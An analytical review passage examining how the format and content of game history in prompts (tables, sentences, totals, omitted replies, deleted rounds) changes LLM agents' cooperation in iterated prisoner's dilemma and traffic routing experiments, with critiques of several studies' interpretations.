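An earlier version of the prompt left out the running point totals, so Llama 2 had to add up the log itself and did much worse on the questions about totals. Fontana and colleagues attributed this to the models' weak arithmetic and added the totals to the final prompt. Part of the improvement is automatic, because the new prompt contained the answer. Including the totals still helps an agent that bases its moves on them, since it no longer has to add them up correctly before every move.

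The harm from reading errors depends on the strategy. Suppose a model misreads each move in the log independently with probability 10%, and its partner has cooperated ten times. A tit-for-tat player needs only the last move, so it goes wrong 10% of the time. A grim-trigger player needs all ten moves and reads them all correctly only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. In the other 65% of cases, it punishes a defection that never happened. Real errors may not be independent, and a model may read the latest rounds best, but an accuracy of 0.8 or 0.9 is less reassuring for a strategy that uses the whole record.

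None of the questions covers a pattern across rounds, such as who defected first or whether the other player retaliates, so a model could answer them all correctly and still misjudge the other player.

### The same history in a table or in sentences

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the form of the record changes how models play. The models played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with the usual payoffs and were told the number of rounds. The main tests used GPT-5.2, and the games were repeated with DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Every model faced four scripted opponents (tit-for-tat, random, always cooperate and always defect) and a copy of itself, with 30 runs per condition.

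The record listed every past round, either in a table with one row per round or in sentences such as "In round 1, you chose…". Each format came with or without summary statistics, which included cooperation rates, total and average payoffs, and a count of each joint outcome.

The researchers also varied the persona, a short description of the character the model should play, by writing it as prose, a bullet list or a small table. In each version, they told the model to maximise its long-term payoff, study the opponent for exploitable patterns and stay competitive.

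*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, a follow-up by the same team (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), gives exact figures for games between two copies of a model. The table lists the change in the cooperation rate, in percentage points.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record: table → sentences | −6.2 | +0.2 | +9.0 | +0.5 |
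| Record: table → table with statistics | −1.3 | +2.7 | +10.7 | +1.0 |
| Record: table → sentences with statistics | −4.3 | +2.5 | +13.8 | +0.5 |
| Persona: prose → bullet list | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Persona: prose → table | −1.2 | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |

Changing the record had small effects on three of the four models. Gemini's shifts were larger but not statistically significant, so its results must have varied by tens of points between runs. Changing the persona from prose to bullets cut GPT-5.2's cooperation from 98.2% to 23.0%, though the first paper reports a 76-point drop. The same change shifted DeepSeek's cooperation by about one point.

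The three personas are worded slightly differently. The prose version mentions staying competitive as a qualification at the end of a sentence, while the bullet list puts "Stay strategic and competitive" on its own line. This difference can't fully explain GPT-5.2's play, because the table has the same line and hardly changed it.

Varying the record had small effects, but the researchers used the prose persona for these tests, and with that persona GPT-5.2 cooperated almost every time. Its record therefore held little except mutual cooperation, which reads much the same in a table or in sentences. DeepSeek's record was probably similar, since the payoff changes that came with its shifts were tiny, about the size expected when a single defection interrupts steady cooperation.

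Scripted opponents put more defections into the record, and in those games the record's form had a larger effect on one model, Claude Haiku. Adding statistics to the sentences changed its cooperation by an average of 11.4 points across the four opponents, compared with 2.3 points against its own copy. The average ignores the direction of each change, so chance differences inflate it. Even so, games between copies look like a weak test of whether a record's form matters.

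A persona can also have little effect in one setting and a large effect in another. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, the table persona left cooperation at 97%. Against a script that always cooperates, the model earned 2.00 points more per round with the table persona than with the prose version. This is the largest gap possible, and it means that the model defected in every round with the table persona and cooperated in every round with the prose one. A model has no record in round 1, so it should open the same way in both settings. But with the table persona it opened with defection against the script and almost always with cooperation against its copy, so the prompts in the two settings must have differed in some other way.

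These results make it risky to compare cooperation rates across studies. The experiments in the earlier sections present the record of past rounds in different ways, which on this evidence might explain a gap of several points. They also describe the player's goal and the moves differently, which could explain a much larger gap. When Ye and colleagues described the moves as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person, GPT-5.2's cooperation rose by 19 points.

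Comparing models within one study is safer because they all get the same prompt, but the ranking may hold only for that prompt. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek would look like opposites with the bullet list, but they would probably look equally cooperative with the prose persona.

### Dropping the agent's own earlier words

The audit always gave the agent the log, but never its own replies from earlier rounds. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing Games* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) compared prompts with and without those replies. Each "full-chat" prompt contained the whole conversation so far, including the agent's reasoning before each earlier move. Each "summary" prompt contained the rules and a list of results. That list is a full log by the definitions above because it covered every round.

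Eighteen copies of GPT-4o played a traffic game for 40 rounds. In the first network, drivers chose between two routes, and each lost 10 points for every driver on their route, plus 210. In equilibrium, nine drivers take each route and each loses 300 points. The second network added a free link that let drivers avoid both of the fixed 210-point stretches. An individual driver always loses fewer points by taking this shortcut. From an even split, a driver who switches to it loses 190 points instead of 300, but if all 18 take it, each loses 360.

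The second network is therefore a social dilemma, in which taking the shortcut corresponds to defecting. In equilibrium, everyone takes it, even though everyone would be better off if nobody did.

Goodyear and colleagues also varied what the record contained. They included either the agent's payoff in each round or its regret, the difference between the payoff of the best available route and that of the chosen one. They listed either everyone's routes or only the agent's own. The table gives the average number of drivers, out of 18, who took the shortcut.

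| Contents of the record | With the agent's old replies | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, everyone's routes | 4.74 | 10.88 |
| Payoffs, own route only | 8.25 | 15.90 |
| Regret, everyone's routes | 9.90 | 17.36 |
| Regret, own route only | 17.52 | 17.71 |

People in a 2009 experiment on the same network averaged 14.82. Removing the old replies moved the agents towards equilibrium in every row, and therefore away from the cooperative outcome, which generally lowered their average payoffs. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the experimenter wants agents to find the selfish optimum or to cooperate.

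In the first network, where there is no such conflict, removing the replies helped. With the replies in the prompt, the less crowded route held only about 15% of the drivers in an average round, compared with about 40% without them and 50% in equilibrium. Drivers kept switching in large numbers from one route to the other. Goodyear and colleagues suggest that agents with the full conversation attended mostly to the latest round, so many of them left the same crowded route at once. They base this on reading some of the replies and call it anecdotal.

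These results apply only partly to the prisoner's dilemma. The drivers couldn't single each other out, so they couldn't reciprocate or forgive. Hiding the others' routes also removed information, whereas hiding the other player's move in the prisoner's dilemma would not. Each of the four outcomes there pays a different amount, so an agent can work out the other player's move from its own move and payoff. GPT-4o is also an older model, and Goodyear and colleagues recommend repeating the test with reasoning models.

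### Deleting part of the record

Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, altered the record in the middle of a game. GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Flash played 20 rounds against a program that always defects. After 14 rounds, the experimenters either left the record alone, deleted the opponent's defections, or cut the record to the last three or the last seven rounds.

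Half of the runs had no history in the prompt. In half of the runs, the agents also wrote a reflection on the game, which stayed in their later prompts regardless of how the record was handled. Each combination of model and prompt had three runs. The table gives the change in the cooperation rate from the first 14 rounds to the last six, in percentage points.

| Record after round 14 | History in the prompt | No history | With reflections | Without reflections |
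|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | −10.0 | −0.7 | −7.8 | −2.9 |
| Opponent's defections deleted | −4.2 | −6.0 | −9.3 | −0.8 |
| Last three rounds only | −7.0 | −1.7 | −5.6 | −3.2 |
| Last seven rounds only | −9.2 | −4.9 | −10.3 | −3.8 |

Cooperation fell by 5.5 points on average. Monoli and colleagues conclude that erasing evidence of defection makes cooperation fall further. Their control contradicts this, because cooperation fell by 5.4 points when the record was unaltered and by 5.1 points when the experimenters deleted the defections.

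The "No history" column shows how much the results vary by chance. Its prompts contained no record to alter, so the four rows repeat the same experiment, yet the results range from −0.7 to −6.0. Among the runs with a history, the drop was smallest with the defections deleted and largest with the untouched record. Deleting the defections may have helped a little, but the six-point gap is barely larger than the variation between identical runs.

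The design also gave cooperation little chance to return. Against a program that always defects, the last three rounds contain only defections, as do the last seven, so shortening the record gives an agent no reason to cooperate again. If the defections were deleted only once, a new one appeared in the next round. In the runs with a history, every agent cooperated in the first round, but after a single defection at most 4% did so in the second. Cooperating with this opponent is also a mistake, so the falling rate may simply mean that the agents were playing better.

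Deleting only the opponent's defections could even make the record look more hostile. In the ten-round example above, the other player defects in round 9 and you retaliate in round 10. With the round 9 defection deleted, your retaliation looks unprovoked. If the models' own moves stayed in the record, then after 14 rounds each agent saw a long run of its own defections with nothing to explain them. An agent that tends to repeat its earlier moves would keep defecting.

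Monoli and colleagues misinterpret two other figures in the paper. They report that agents retaliated after 91.7% of the opponent's defections and forgave 8.3%, but the 91.7% measures persistence, the rate at which agents that had just defected did so again. The opponent defected in every round, yet only 1,846 of the 2,496 counted transitions start from defection and the other 650 start from cooperation, so the starting move must be the agent's own.

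They also describe 50% as the models' baseline level of cooperation, because agents with neither history nor reflections cooperated in 50.00% of moves both before and after round 14. More likely, two of the four models always cooperated under that prompt and the other two never did. Over all conditions before the deletion, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cooperated in more than 40% of their moves, while o4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in less than 10%.

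The reflections are notes that remain after the deletion. Cooperation fell by 8.3 points among agents that wrote them and by 2.7 points among the others. Monoli and colleagues argue that the notes keep agents to their earlier judgment after the evidence for it is gone. That may be right, but the drop was also five points larger with reflections when nobody had altered the record. If the notes described an opponent who always defects, they were also accurate, and agents did well to follow them. Testing whether notes make agents rigid requires an opponent that changes its behaviour, so that the notes go out of date.

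Liu and colleagues restored cooperation by filling the record of past rounds with invented cooperative moves, but their agents played copies of themselves, which could cooperate in return.

An agent has no memory outside the prompt to check a record against, but a record that includes both a full log and totals allows a partial check. Suppose someone changes round 9 of the ten-round log to mutual cooperation but leaves the totals unchanged. The log then shows ten cooperative moves by the other player, and the totals show nine. An agent that compared the two could tell that something was wrong, but an agent with only the log or only a summary could not.
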